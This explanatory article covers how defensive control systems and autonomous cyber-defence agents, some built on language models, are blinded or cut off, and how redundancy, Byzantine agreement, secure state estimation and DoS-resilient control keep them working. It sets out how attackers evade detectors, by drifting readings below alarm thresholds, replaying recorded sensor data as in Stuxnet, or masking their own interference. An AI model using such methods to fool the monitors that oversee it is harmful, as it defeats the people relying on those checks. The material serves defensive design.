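# How defensive AI systems are blinded or immobilised, and how they are built to keep working

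## How a defensive system can be cut off from the world

A defensive system monitors something of value, such as an office network, a power grid, a stretch of border or the airspace over a city, and intervenes when it detects an attack. It may be as simple as a relay that trips when a current runs too high, or as complicated as a language model that reads security logs. Any such system needs information about what is happening outside it and a way to act on that information. An attacker who takes away either one does not need to trick the system, because its decisions will be uninformed or have no effect.

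*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2019) mentions an early machine for sensing and correcting speed, the steam governor of 1788, which sat on the engine it regulated. Digital electronics and then computer networks let engineers place controllers away from their sensors and the pumps or valves they command, sometimes in another building or city. This is convenient, but readings and commands now travel over connections that an attacker can reach.

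### The loop and its links

Control engineers describe a defensive system as a loop. Sensors (any channel through which the system gets information about the world) send readings to a decision-maker, which sends commands to actuators (any channel through which the system changes the world). Those changes then show up in the next round of readings.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments on practice networks in which a defending agent faces an attacking one. The defender checks system logs and network traffic at intervals for signs of an attack, such as failed logins, port scans (systematic probing for open connections) or unauthorised programs. When it finds some, a large language model picks a response: add a firewall rule, kill a process, change passwords, isolate a machine, or set up a decoy. The defender runs on a separate computer and has a map of the network, administrator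 passwords and access to the monitoring software that gathers records from all the machines. On one platform it also got a 30-minute head start to look around and tighten security.

An attacker can cut this loop in five places.

The first part an attacker can disable is the sensor, which here is the software on each machine that records logins and program starts. Whoever controls the machine may be able to stop the recording. The sensor's data then has to reach the decision-maker. The defender reads it through central monitoring software instead of checking each machine, so an attacker who takes that software down blinds the defender everywhere at once. The decision-maker needs a processor, electricity and a working model, plus an internet connection if the model runs on somebody else's servers. Its commands need a path back, which here depends on administrator passwords, so an attacker can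 break that path by changing a password or cutting a cable. The last part is the actuator, such as the firewall. If the attacker has tampered with it, it may accept a new rule but still let the traffic through.

A defensive system often has a sixth connection, the channel it uses to report to a human operator. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which presents another autonomous cyber defender, argues that such a system must recognise the limit of what it can do alone and report to an operator with enough context to finish the job.

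Even with every link intact, the defender has a limited view of the network. *Ask the Expert* (2026) models network defence as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting under uncertainty. In this model, the defender never observes the network's true state. It receives delayed and partial observations (alerts from machines, traffic measurements) that reflect the consequences of a break-in but do not give the attacker's position. Because these reports are normally late and incomplete, the defender has a harder time distinguishing an attack on its sources of information from ordinary delays and gaps.

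### Four ways to cut a link

An attacker can disable a component by destroying it, switching it off or wiping its software. An attacker can also leave the component intact and block its signal, as jamming does to a radio, or feed the link false data, as in spoofing, where a receiver accepts a counterfeit signal as real. Another method is to flood the link with more data than it can carry or process, so that genuine messages arrive too late or get lost.

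Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, sort these into two groups. Disabling, blocking and flooding are denial of service: readings or commands fail to arrive. False data is deception, and it covers more than a wrong number, because a correct measurement with the wrong time or the wrong sender attached to it deceives just as well. They then write both groups into one pair of equations:

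$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k + \Gamma r_k$$

$$y_k = Cx_k + \Psi z_k$$

The vector $x_k$ is the true state of the system at time step $k$, such as the water levels in several tanks. The commands are $u_k$, the readings are $y_k$, and $w_k$ is random disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes when left alone, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ how the readings depend on it. The two terms at the end represent everything the attacker does, and $\Gamma$ and $\Psi$ determine where the interference enters.

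To block a command he needs $\Gamma = B$ and $r_k = -u_k$, so that his term cancels the command exactly. To block a sensor he needs $\Psi = C$ and $z_k = -x_k$, and the reading comes out as zero. Other values of $r_k$ and $z_k$ give deception. So denial of service is, in this notation, the special case in which the false signal happens to erase the true one. (It is also a slightly dangerous convention, since a zero can mean "no data" or "the tank is empty".)

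### What the defender notices

A defender can notice at once when reports stop, but only if it expects them at known times, such as every few seconds. Disabled and blocked links then tend to be easy to notice, and so does a flooded link, because of the backlog. According to the entries on loss of view and loss of control in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, no standard detection method exists for either. An attacker can also interfere selectively, since a few missing log entries are much less conspicuous than total silence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes partial compromise, in which the attacker controls some machines but not all, and can drop, delay, replay, invent or distort only some of the data streams that reach the defender.

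Operators can notice a problem without recognising it as an attack. In early 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms went unreported, and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. According to Cárdenas and colleagues, the operators first suspected a leak, then saw valves open without a command and still did not suspect an attack. It took them months of logging to discover that counterfeit controllers were sending the commands. A former employee of the contractor was responsible, and he carried out 46 reported attacks before he was caught.

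An attacker can stay hidden by feeding a system false data. Many controllers use a model of the system to predict each sensor reading, and raise an alarm if the reading they receive differs too much from the prediction. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to evade this check. An attacker who knows the system's behaviour and the alarm threshold can shift the readings slowly enough to keep each difference small. One who knows nothing about the physics can record normal readings and replay them, but he needs access to all the sensors. The most capable attacker alters both commands and readings, using his own model of the system to subtract the effects of his interference. The controller cannot tell the result from normal operation as long as it is physically plausible.

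This kind of knowledge takes resources to acquire, though perhaps fewer than defenders would hope. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) cites earlier work showing that even an attacker with limited resources can design undetectable false data against some estimators. Defenders can detect replayed readings by adding a faint random signal to their own commands and checking for its trace in the readings, since an old recording won't contain the current signal.

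Stuxnet, the malware that security researchers discovered in 2010 and linked to Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of the hidden kind. Its first target was a defensive system without AI, made up of industrial controllers that closed valves around any centrifuge in trouble so that the others could keep running. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an early variant placed itself between the controllers' program and the electrical signals. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop, both to the control-room screens and to any automatic alarms, while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in and could not get out. The legitimate program kept running on the fake readings, but its commands had no effect. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found the same recording in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a separate analysis for the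 security company Symantec, but caution that nobody knows whether this attack succeeded. The variant discovered in 2010 still carried the replay code but did not run it. Instead, it changed rotor speeds and suspended the legitimate program while it did so. The controller's memory then stopped updating, so any screen that displayed the speeds would have shown the last normal values. These would have looked right because rotor speed is constant in ordinary operation.

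### Loss of view and loss of control

Such cuts can cause loss of view, where the operator or controller no longer receives true readings from the system being monitored. They can also cause loss of control, where commands no longer reach the equipment or no longer take effect. Stuxnet caused both without giving any sign of either.

MITRE's catalogue makes finer distinctions, mainly by how long the damage lasts. *Denial of View* (2020) covers cases where the operators' view returns once the interference stops, as with jamming. *Loss of View* (2020) covers sustained blindness that somebody has to fix on site, by restarting the equipment or running it by hand, though the physical process may continue undisturbed in the meantime. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers false readings and warns that operators who trust them may issue harmful commands themselves. *Loss of Control* (2020) describes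 an inability to issue commands that persists after the attacker has gone.

Operators often lose the ability to monitor and control equipment at the same time, because both depend on the same device. In 2026 attackers changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at American water utilities, which left the utilities unable to monitor or control their equipment. The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 had the same effect by destroying devices. When attackers locked Ukrainian grid operators out of their equipment in 2015, staff restored much of the power manually.

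### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a lost link keeps a defensive system from completing a check, the system either lets the action through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

On 7 March 2008 a nuclear power plant shut down because of a software update. Cárdenas and colleagues recount that a monitoring computer on the plant's business network rebooted after the update and reset data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the water reservoirs that cool the fuel rods, and stopped the plant. The plant failed closed, meaning that it stopped when the data it needed to keep running was missing. The shutdown was unnecessary, but if the reservoirs really had been low when the data was lost, a fail-open design would have kept the reactor running with too little cooling water.

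An attacker makes the choice harder because he can cause the failure deliberately. He can cut off a fail-open defender's sensor and then attack unchecked, while against a fail-closed defender cutting the sensor may be enough, since the defender then stops the plant itself. The sensible setting depends on what the check controls, and a single system may well need different settings for different actions. Blocking an unknown program does little harm on an office laptop but could do a great deal on a hospital ward.

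### Redundancy, isolation and fallback

Engineers were protecting systems against breakdowns long before they worried about hackers. Cardenas points out that these protections generally assume failures are independent and not malicious. The three kinds of protection below all come from that earlier work, and each needs some adjustment when an opponent chooses which parts fail.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. Power grids follow a rule known as N-1: the grid must be able to lose any one of its N components, such as a generator or a transmission line, and keep delivering electricity. A spare sensor can take over if the main one stops reporting, and comparing their readings can reveal false data, so MITRE recommends a separate communication channel to check the data from the main one. The number of spares needed depends on how many the attacker can corrupt.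 Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. Two identical sensors with the same software flaw are vulnerable to this, so MITRE advises building the backup channel from different technology, for example a mobile network beside a wired one. Even the N-1 rule relies on protective equipment reacting as its owners configured it, and Cardenas notes that an attacker can change the configuration.

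Isolation means separating components or networks so that a compromise in one cannot spread to another. Designers can do this in advance by dividing a network into segments and keeping backups away from the office computers, or a defender can do it during an attack by cutting off an infected machine. The defender in the practice-network experiments is isolated in advance because it runs on its own computer, and it can isolate other machines during an attack. However, its administrator passwords work across every boundary, so an attacker who steals them can cross those boundaries too. Isolation also cuts connections that were in use. A machine cut off from the network stops sending its logs unless the defender has kept a channel open for them, so containment can slightly reduce what the defender sees.

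Fallback modes are simpler ways of operating when the normal one is unavailable or can't be trusted. The fallback may be a basic, well-tested controller or a person turning valves by hand. A safety system is an extreme version, whose sole purpose, as MITRE describes it, is to make the process fail in a predetermined safe way. Milder versions aim at graceful degradation, which means losing some performance after damage instead of the whole function. For example, when a power grid's frequency falls too low, it disconnects some customers but keeps supplying hospitals. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues favour a definition of resilience that requires crucial functions to stay fully correct during the attack, lets others suffer for a while, and requires normal operation to return within a cost limit set in advance. A fallback mode only helps if something triggers the switch to it. A dead sensor can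 do that, but if an attacker replays a recording of normal readings, the screens look normal and the plant stays in automatic, however good its manual mode is.

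## How much redundancy a partly compromised system needs

Suppose several gauges measure the water level in one tank, and an attacker can compromise at most $f$ of them. If he can only stop gauges from reporting, $f+1$ are enough, because at least one still reports the true level. If he can make them report false levels, the controller needs $2f+1$ gauges and a majority vote, because at least $f+1$ of them will report the true level. With only $2f$, he can make half the gauges report the same false level, and the controller can't tell which half is correct.

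If at most $f$ gauges give false readings, detecting a false level takes $f+1$ gauges and correcting it takes $2f+1$. With $f+1$, at least one gauge is accurate, so a false level always produces a disagreement, but the controller doesn't know which reading is false. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates both counts to error-correcting codes, which add symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Any two valid messages must differ in more than $f$ places for the receiver to detect $f$ damaged symbols, and in more than $2f$ places for it to correct them. A row of gauges on one tank is about the simplest such code, since it repeats a single number. If $s$ gauges stop reporting and $f$ others give false readings, the system needs $s+2f+1$ gauges in all, because the controller ignores the $s$ missing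 readings and needs $2f+1$ gauges among the rest.

Real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody attacks them. Mishra and colleagues give the example of three noisy sensors, one of which the attacker controls. Without noise, the two uncompromised sensors would match exactly and a majority vote would be easy. Noise makes all three differ, so a small difference may or may not be a sign of an attack. Their method therefore tests each pair over a long run of readings. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings and a model of how the quantity moves, and keeps a pair if its readings differ from the filter's estimate by no more than noise would explain. A pair that includes the compromised sensor can still pass, but only if the attacker's changes are too small to make the estimate noticeably worse.

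They also prove that no method can guarantee better accuracy than the uncompromised sensors alone would give in the worst case, because the attacker can always make the sensors he controls useless by setting them to zero. Their estimator reaches that limit once there are enough sensors to outvote the compromised ones, so false readings then reduce the guaranteed accuracy no more than missing readings would.

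### Computers that have to agree

A majority vote assumes a single controller that receives every reading. But many systems run several computers so that they can keep working if one fails, and a compromised component can send different values to different computers. The computers may then reach different answers even if each one takes the vote correctly.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models a partly compromised system as a group of generals camped around an enemy city, who communicate only by messenger and some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$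 generals.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't cope with one traitor. In one case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. In the other, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on his order. In both cases, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 has to obey the order to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

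A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order from the commander and again from the other loyal lieutenant, which outvotes the false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result. (They need a default, such as retreat, in case there is no majority.)

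Three generals cannot always reach agreement if one is a traitor, and neither can $3f$ generals with $f$ traitors. If the larger group could, three generals could too, by each simulating a camp of $f$ generals. In his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the algorithm for four computers and Pease with its extension to $3f+1$. The extension needs $f+1$ rounds of messages, and the number of messages rises steeply with $f$.

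The $3f+1$ requirement can also be derived from the possibility that messages are late. A computer in a group of $n$ can't wait for more than $n-f$ replies, because the other $f$ may never come. But the missing replies might be from honest computers on a slow connection, in which case all $f$ compromised computers are among those that answered. For the $n-2f$ honest replies to outnumber the $f$ false ones, $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

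Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement. A treacherous lieutenant can't fake a signed order from the commander, and the lieutenants can expose a commander who signs contradictory orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. Signatures are therefore often a cheap substitute for extra computers, but only while the keys stay secret. If an attacker copies a loyal computer's signing key, that computer must be counted as a traitor.

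### Sensors on something that moves

The gauges on the tank all measure the same quantity. More often each sensor measures something different, and the laws of motion connect the readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many liars such a system can tolerate. They use a version of the equations in the previous section:

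$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + e_k$$

As before, $x_k$ is the state and $y_k$ the readings, now from $p$ sensors. The attack $e_k$ is zero for every uncompromised sensor and can take any value for the others. The attacker controls at most $f$ sensors and keeps the same ones throughout, which is a reasonable assumption if taking over a sensor is slow compared with reading it.

Their result is that the controller can recover the state exactly if and only if the state would remain recoverable after the removal of any $2f$ sensors. Written out, every nonzero difference $z$ between two possible states has to satisfy

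$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2f$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ lists the sensors whose readings would differ and $T$ is the number of time steps. The formula counts the sensors that would ever react to the difference between the two states.

The count must exceed $2f$ because the controller could otherwise confuse two states. If only $2f$ sensors can tell the states apart, half of them can give the readings for one state while the other half give the readings for the other. The controller then can't tell which half is compromised. If more than $2f$ sensors react to the difference, any false explanation would require more than $f$ compromised sensors. Waiting longer can raise the number of compromised sensors the system tolerates, but only until $T$ reaches the number of variables in the state.

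For example, suppose a vehicle moving along a track at constant speed has three position sensors and two speed sensors. If any two sensors are removed, at least one position sensor is left. It gives the position directly, and the change between its readings gives the speed. The system can therefore tolerate one sensor that sends false readings. It can't tolerate two, because removing four sensors could take away all three position sensors, and speed alone doesn't reveal position. When sensors stop reporting and the controller detects this, only the lost sensors have to be removed, so the vehicle can tolerate losing two.

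Now put numbers on it. The vehicle is at 100 metres and moves at 10 metres per second. One speed sensor reports 25 and the other 10, which looks like a tie, but the position sensors read 100, 110 and 120 metres in successive seconds and settle the matter. Suppose instead that two position sensors report 150, 160 and 170. The honest one still reads 100, 110 and 120, and the speed sensors report 10, which fits both stories. The vote goes two to one for the wrong position. (Spoofed satellite navigation is difficult to correct from speed readings for the same reason.)

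Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system with $p$ sensors can tolerate $p/2$ or more compromised ones, and that almost all systems can tolerate the largest whole number below $p/2$. A system with five sensors would therefore be expected to tolerate two. "Almost all" means that if the entries of the matrices $A$ and $C$ were chosen at random, the probability of an exception would be zero. But the matrices of real systems are not random. Each sensor measures one thing and gives no information about the rest, so exceptions are common in practice.

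Fawzi and colleagues tested their method on a model power grid with five generators and 35 sensors, of which 34 measure power and one measures the rotor angle of a generator. If an attacker controls the angle sensor, the state cannot be recovered even if every other sensor is accurate, so by the strict rule the grid tolerates no compromised sensors. For their simulations, they assumed the attacker could not reach the angle sensor and picked the compromised sensors at random. They ran 200 simulations for each number of compromised sensors, and the method found the true state every time with up to four and more than 90% of the time with up to twelve. These results are encouraging for random damage, but an attacker who had studied the grid would start with the angle sensor.

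A designer can sometimes make a system tolerate more compromised sensors without adding sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider a system with a local controller, whose wired connection the attacker can't reach, and a remote monitor, which receives sensor readings over vulnerable links. They show that the local controller can usually change how the system moves so that the monitor tolerates the maximum number of compromised sensors. In the vehicle example, if the local controller pushes the vehicle back towards a fixed point, with more force the further away it is, changes in speed depend on position. Every difference between two states then eventually shows up on all five sensors, so the monitor can tolerate two compromised ones.

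*Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) sets a weaker requirement, that the estimate stay within a fixed distance of the truth in a system with noise. Sensors then don't have to cover any part of the state that settles by itself, such as a room's temperature, which always drifts back to the temperature outside. After any $2f$ sensors are removed, the rest only need to determine the parts that don't settle. A naturally stable plant may therefore need far fewer sensors, but the vehicle needs just as many, because an error in position doesn't fade.

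### Finding the liars

These results guarantee that the readings contain enough information, but the controller still has to extract it. Fawzi and colleagues describe the ideal method as a search for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the data. This search is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Even working out how many compromised sensors a system tolerates can mean checking every subset of its sensors, and 35 sensors have about 34 billion subsets.

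Nakahira and Mo run a separate estimator for each group of sensors that would remain uncompromised if the attacker controlled $f$ of them. They discard an estimator once its sensors' readings differ from its predictions by more than noise could explain, and combine the remaining estimates. The vehicle with one compromised sensor needs five estimators. A system with 35 sensors needs 52,360 estimators for four compromised sensors and more than 800 million for twelve.

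Fawzi and colleagues get around this with an approximation. Their method adds up the sizes of the sensors' disagreements with a proposed state instead of counting the sensors that disagree. Computers can solve this version quickly, but it loses some of the guarantee. On a randomly generated system with 20 sensors, the method always recovered the state with up to five sensors giving false readings, although in theory recovery is possible with up to nine for almost every system of that size.

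Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, report cases where the approximation gives a wrong answer, so they speed up the exact search instead. Their program labels each sensor honest or attacked, checks whether some state fits all the readings from the supposedly honest ones, and uses each contradiction to rule out further combinations. In their simulations it ran about ten times faster than the alternatives and kept its guarantee. They also tested it on controlling an unmanned ground vehicle. Nakahira and Mo point out that the worst case is still combinatorial. For a controller that needs an answer several times a second, the worst-case search time may matter as much as the number of sensors.

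### When the attacker also controls actuators

So far we have assumed that the controller has an accurate record of the commands the equipment carried out. If the attacker can alter commands on their way to the actuators, the controller no longer has that record and can't calculate the next state from the last one. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the rule to this case. If up to $s$ sensors and $r$ actuators are attacked, the state must remain recoverable after the removal of any $2s$ sensors, even if the behaviour of any $2r$ actuators is unknown.

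The rule's limit of half the sensors holds for every system, but in some systems the controller can still work out the state when the attacker holds every actuator. The vehicle is one example, even if the attacker controls its only motor and one of its five sensors. Removing any two sensors still leaves a position sensor, and successive positions give the speed one step late, whatever the motor is doing. Similarly, in Fawzi and colleagues' simulated grid, the number of attacked generators made almost no difference to how often their method recovered the state.

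Recovering the state doesn't guarantee control over it. The vehicle's controller can determine exactly where the vehicle is and detect that the motor isn't responding, but it has no other way to stop the vehicle. Fawzi and colleagues note that when the attacker controls actuators, there is in general no control law that brings the system to rest. For attacks on sensors alone, they prove that if any controller can stabilise the system quickly enough despite $f$ compromised sensors, the state can be recovered too. A designer can therefore build the estimator first and attach an ordinary controller to it without losing resilience, but a more sophisticated controller won't reduce the number of sensors needed.

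### How long a control loop lasts without data

Extra sensors do not help if the attacker jams the connection they all share. The controller then has no readings to vote on, and the important measure is how long the system can run without them.

Take the error to be the distance between where the system is and where it should be. Suppose that the controller shrinks the error to 0.8 times its size in each step in which data gets through, and that the error grows by a factor of 1.1 in each blocked step. If a fraction $b$ of $N$ steps is blocked, the error ends up multiplied by $1.1^{bN}\times 0.8^{(1-b)N}$. This is less than one when

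$$b < \frac{-\ln 0.8}{\ln 1.1-\ln 0.8} = \frac{0.223}{0.095+0.223} \approx 0.70$$

so the error shrinks in the long run if the attacker blocks fewer than about 70% of the steps. The controller can lose most of its data and still win, because in this system one open step repairs more than two blocked ones.

However, a system that would recover in the long run may fail before then. If the attacker blocks 60 steps out of 100, the error always ends at about 4% of its starting size, but the order of the steps determines how large it gets along the way. If he repeats a pattern of three blocked steps and two open ones, the error never exceeds 1.33 times its starting value. If he blocks the first 60 steps in a row, it reaches about 300 times that value before it starts to fall, and by then the tank has overflowed. A system that becomes unsafe when the error doubles can survive seven blocked steps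 in a row but not eight. A designer needs to know this second limit, on consecutive blocked steps, to decide when, for example, a simpler backup controller should take over.

De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, prove a general version. In their model an attack blocks readings and commands together, and the actuator goes on applying the last command that reached it. They make no assumption about the attacker's strategy or knowledge. They only limit how often he can start a blockage and what share of the time he can keep the connection down, with some allowance for bursts. The system remains stable if

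$$\frac{\Delta_*}{\tau_D}+\frac{1}{T} < \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}$$

The right side is the same ratio that gave 70% above. The error shrinks at a rate of at least $\omega_1$ while data flows and grows at a rate of at most $\omega_2$ during a blockage. On the left, $1/T$ is the long-run share of time that the attacker blocks, and $\tau_D$ is the average time from the start of one blockage to the start of the next. $\Delta_*$ is the longest that the controller waits to try again after a failed transmission.

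The $\Delta_*$ term is needed because each blockage affects the controller for slightly longer than the jamming lasts. If the jamming stops just after a failed transmission attempt, the system runs on an old command until the next attempt. An attacker can exploit this with many short bursts, which require little total jamming time. De Persis and Tesi have the controller transmit more often after a failed attempt, which makes $\Delta_*$ smaller and lets the system tolerate more jamming.

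In their example, the ratio on the right is one-fifth, so the system stays stable with up to 20% of its transmissions blocked if the controller retries at its fastest rate. They also warn that the longer the period over which the 20% is averaged, the more transmissions the attacker can block in a row and the larger the overshoot. The allowance for bursts is an exponent in their formula for the size of the error, so the error can rise steeply as the allowance grows. They define stability to mean that the error eventually settles, however high it climbs first.

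Guarantees of this kind can be very cautious. De Persis and Tesi calculate that one unstable system is certain to survive if the attacker blocks about 3% of the time. In their simulation of the same system, the controller copes with a randomly generated attack that blocks about 42% of the time. The 3% guarantee holds against every attacker within the limits, but an attack designed to do harm could well succeed with less blocking than the random one used. The real limit lies somewhere between the two figures, but these results don't show where.

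A better controller can help a system withstand longer and more frequent blockages. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2016) describes controllers designed to maximise both the duration and the frequency that a system can tolerate. They contain a model of the process that predicts its state during a blockage, and they reset the prediction when real data arrives. The predictions are only useful if the resulting commands reach the equipment, so the model has to be on the actuator's side of the blockage.

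An attacker who can only block data gains more by waiting until the system is changing, such as during start-up or a response to another attack. Work cited by Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues found that blocking data has little effect on a system that has already settled, whereas false data can quickly drive it into an unsafe state. The example above shows why blocking has little effect, since 1.1 times an error of nearly zero is still nearly zero.

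### Failures that arrive together

All these counts assume a value for $f$. They give the number of sensors or computers a system needs if an attacker can reach two, but not whether an attacker who has reached two can reach the others just as easily. For accidental failures, engineers at least have a way to estimate how likely the other components are to fail once two have failed.

Suppose that each of three sensors fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are down together, so that a majority vote no longer works, is

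$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a common cause, such as a shared power supply, which takes out all three at once. Each sensor still fails 1% of the time. The shared event happens 0.1% of the time, and separate failures make up the other 0.9%. The chance of losing two or more is now

$$0.001 + 0.999\times(3\times 0.009^2\times 0.991 + 0.009^3) \approx 0.0012$$

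or about 0.12%, four times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. The chance of losing all three rises far more, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

Adding more sensors of the same type helps little. With five independent sensors, the chance of losing the majority would be about 0.001%. With the common cause it is 0.10%, barely better than with three, because the shared event disables all five. Keeping three sensors but making them less alike would help much more. If only a hundredth of their failures were shared instead of a tenth, the chance of losing the majority would drop to about 0.04%.

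An attacker is worse than a faulty power supply because he looks for a common cause of failure. If he finds a flaw that all three devices share, close to 100% of failures will affect all three.

Something close to this happened in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's separate safety system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which were industrial computers without AI. Each controller had three main processors that ran the same program in parallel and voted, so one broken processor could neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. This design follows the $2f+1$ rule for a single fault ($f=1$).

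The attackers got into the engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety controllers, and from there used the Triton malware to change what the controllers ran. The controllers have a physical key switch meant to prevent such changes during normal operation, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. An altered controller could have failed to respond to a dangerous pressure or temperature, and staff might not have noticed the change until the plant needed the controller to act.

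On 4 August 2017 some of the controllers shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that December that the redundant processors had failed a check comparing their program code. The controllers treated the mismatch as an internal fault and failed closed, which stopped the process. FireEye judged that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while still developing the ability to do physical damage. According to later accounts, the same malware had already stopped part of the plant in June, but engineers had mistaken that for an ordinary equipment fault.

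The comparison between processors exposed the attack before anyone was hurt, but only because the copies differed, which seems to have been the attackers' mistake. Had the same altered program run correctly on all three processors, the check would have passed. Three copies protect against a fault in one of them, but the three processors in a Triconex controller shared their firmware and any flaw in it, took their program from the same workstation, and relied on the same key switch. An attacker who controlled the workstation didn't have to defeat the processors one by one, so a vote designed to tolerate one compromised processor ($f=1$) was up against an attack on all three ($f=3$).

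## A cyber-defence agent designed to work while cut off

Organisations commonly defend their computers through a central service. Software on each machine sends records to the service, where analysts and larger programs look for signs of an attack and send back instructions. The machines therefore all depend on one source, as did the three processors in the Saudi safety controllers, which took their program from a single workstation. If malware degrades the connection to the centre, every machine that relies on it loses that defence. Malware that spoofs the connection may instead send the centre false reports that nothing is wrong.

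From 2016 to 2019 a NATO research group designed a program that would run on a military vehicle, ship or drone and fight malware that had already got in, even with no outside connection. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) gives a general plan of the program's parts and the information that passes between them, which different countries could follow to build compatible versions. The group assumed that at least one computer on board is compromised, or suspected to be, and that nobody on board has the skill or time to hunt malware. They also assumed that the enemy may be jamming the radio, or that the crew may have to stop transmitting to avoid detection. An AICA therefore has to detect the malware, choose a response and carry it out by itself.

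A human controller can watch, direct and update the agent whenever the connection works. Unlike most fallback modes, working without the connection gives the agent more authority while nobody can check what it is doing.

### Resident or remote

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) warns that malware can disable security programs on the same machine or feed them false information. A defender elsewhere on the network avoids this, but it can't inspect the machine's file system. De Lucia and her co-authors propose putting the agent on the same physical device but outside its operating system, separated from it at the hardware level. The agent would have secure access to all the files, and they expect that malware in the operating system could neither detect it nor tamper with it.

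Kott and colleagues leave open how the agents should be organised. One option is a group of specialists, each doing one job such as sensing or planning. If an attacker disables the planner, the others can no longer turn what they detect into a response, and Kott and colleagues don't answer their own question of how a replacement would recover the lost planner's memory. Another option is a master agent that decides for a set of clients. The clients may be simple scripts, or full copies of the master that can take over from it. A third option is a network of equals, which doesn't depend on a master. An agent cut off from the rest can go on protecting its own part of the vehicle, but the agents have a harder time coordinating.

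The case for a resident defender depends heavily on how likely the machine is to lose contact, which is almost certain for a drone behind enemy lines. An office with several independent connections probably won't lose them all, and it can keep its defender on a separate computer, as in the practice-network experiments described earlier. A small resident agent could still be useful as a fallback.

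### What each part does under attack

An AICA's sensing component collects data about the agent's own memory and functions, the machine's files and logs, and the network traffic. It checks and cleans all incoming data, including messages from other agents and the command centre, because an attacker may try to inject false or meaningless data. But sensing can give the agent away. A program normally reads a file or a sensor by making a request to the operating system, and malware may intercept that request. When concealment matters, Kott and colleagues propose that the agent take readings only when it needs them. They concede that this may cut the agent off from outside orders.

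In one of the designers' own examples, malware enters a vehicle's management computer during maintenance and spreads to the battle management system and then to the radios. The agent gets no information about the first infection. It detects an unusual connection, then a change in the battle management system, then an attempt on the radios, but it gets no information when that attempt succeeds. It therefore has grounds to suspect, but doesn't know, that it has lost the equipment it would use to call for help.

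The next component compares these readings with a world model, which records how the machine behaves when healthy, what known attacks look like and what has happened so far. The group expects that a baseline of normal behaviour is achievable because most army systems have precisely defined operating limits. The model would also cover damaged states of the agent itself, which could let it recognise when something is wrong with its own parts. The group has not settled how the agent would do this reliably. It lists a theory of "self-assurance" among its research challenges, and this release of the architecture does not describe how the agent monitors its own security. A detailed model also uses memory and processing power, which makes the agent easier to find.

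Planning uses two functions:

$$A = f_a(s), \qquad S' = f_w(s,a)$$

The first takes the current state $s$ and returns the set $A$ of possible actions. The second takes a state and an action $a$ and returns the set $S'$ of states that might follow. Suppose a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and an unknown radio transmission has appeared. The agent could do nothing, shut down a radio, or shut down the whole computer system. It might predict that shutting down the radio will leave a weapon malfunctioning, and then work out what it could do in that state.

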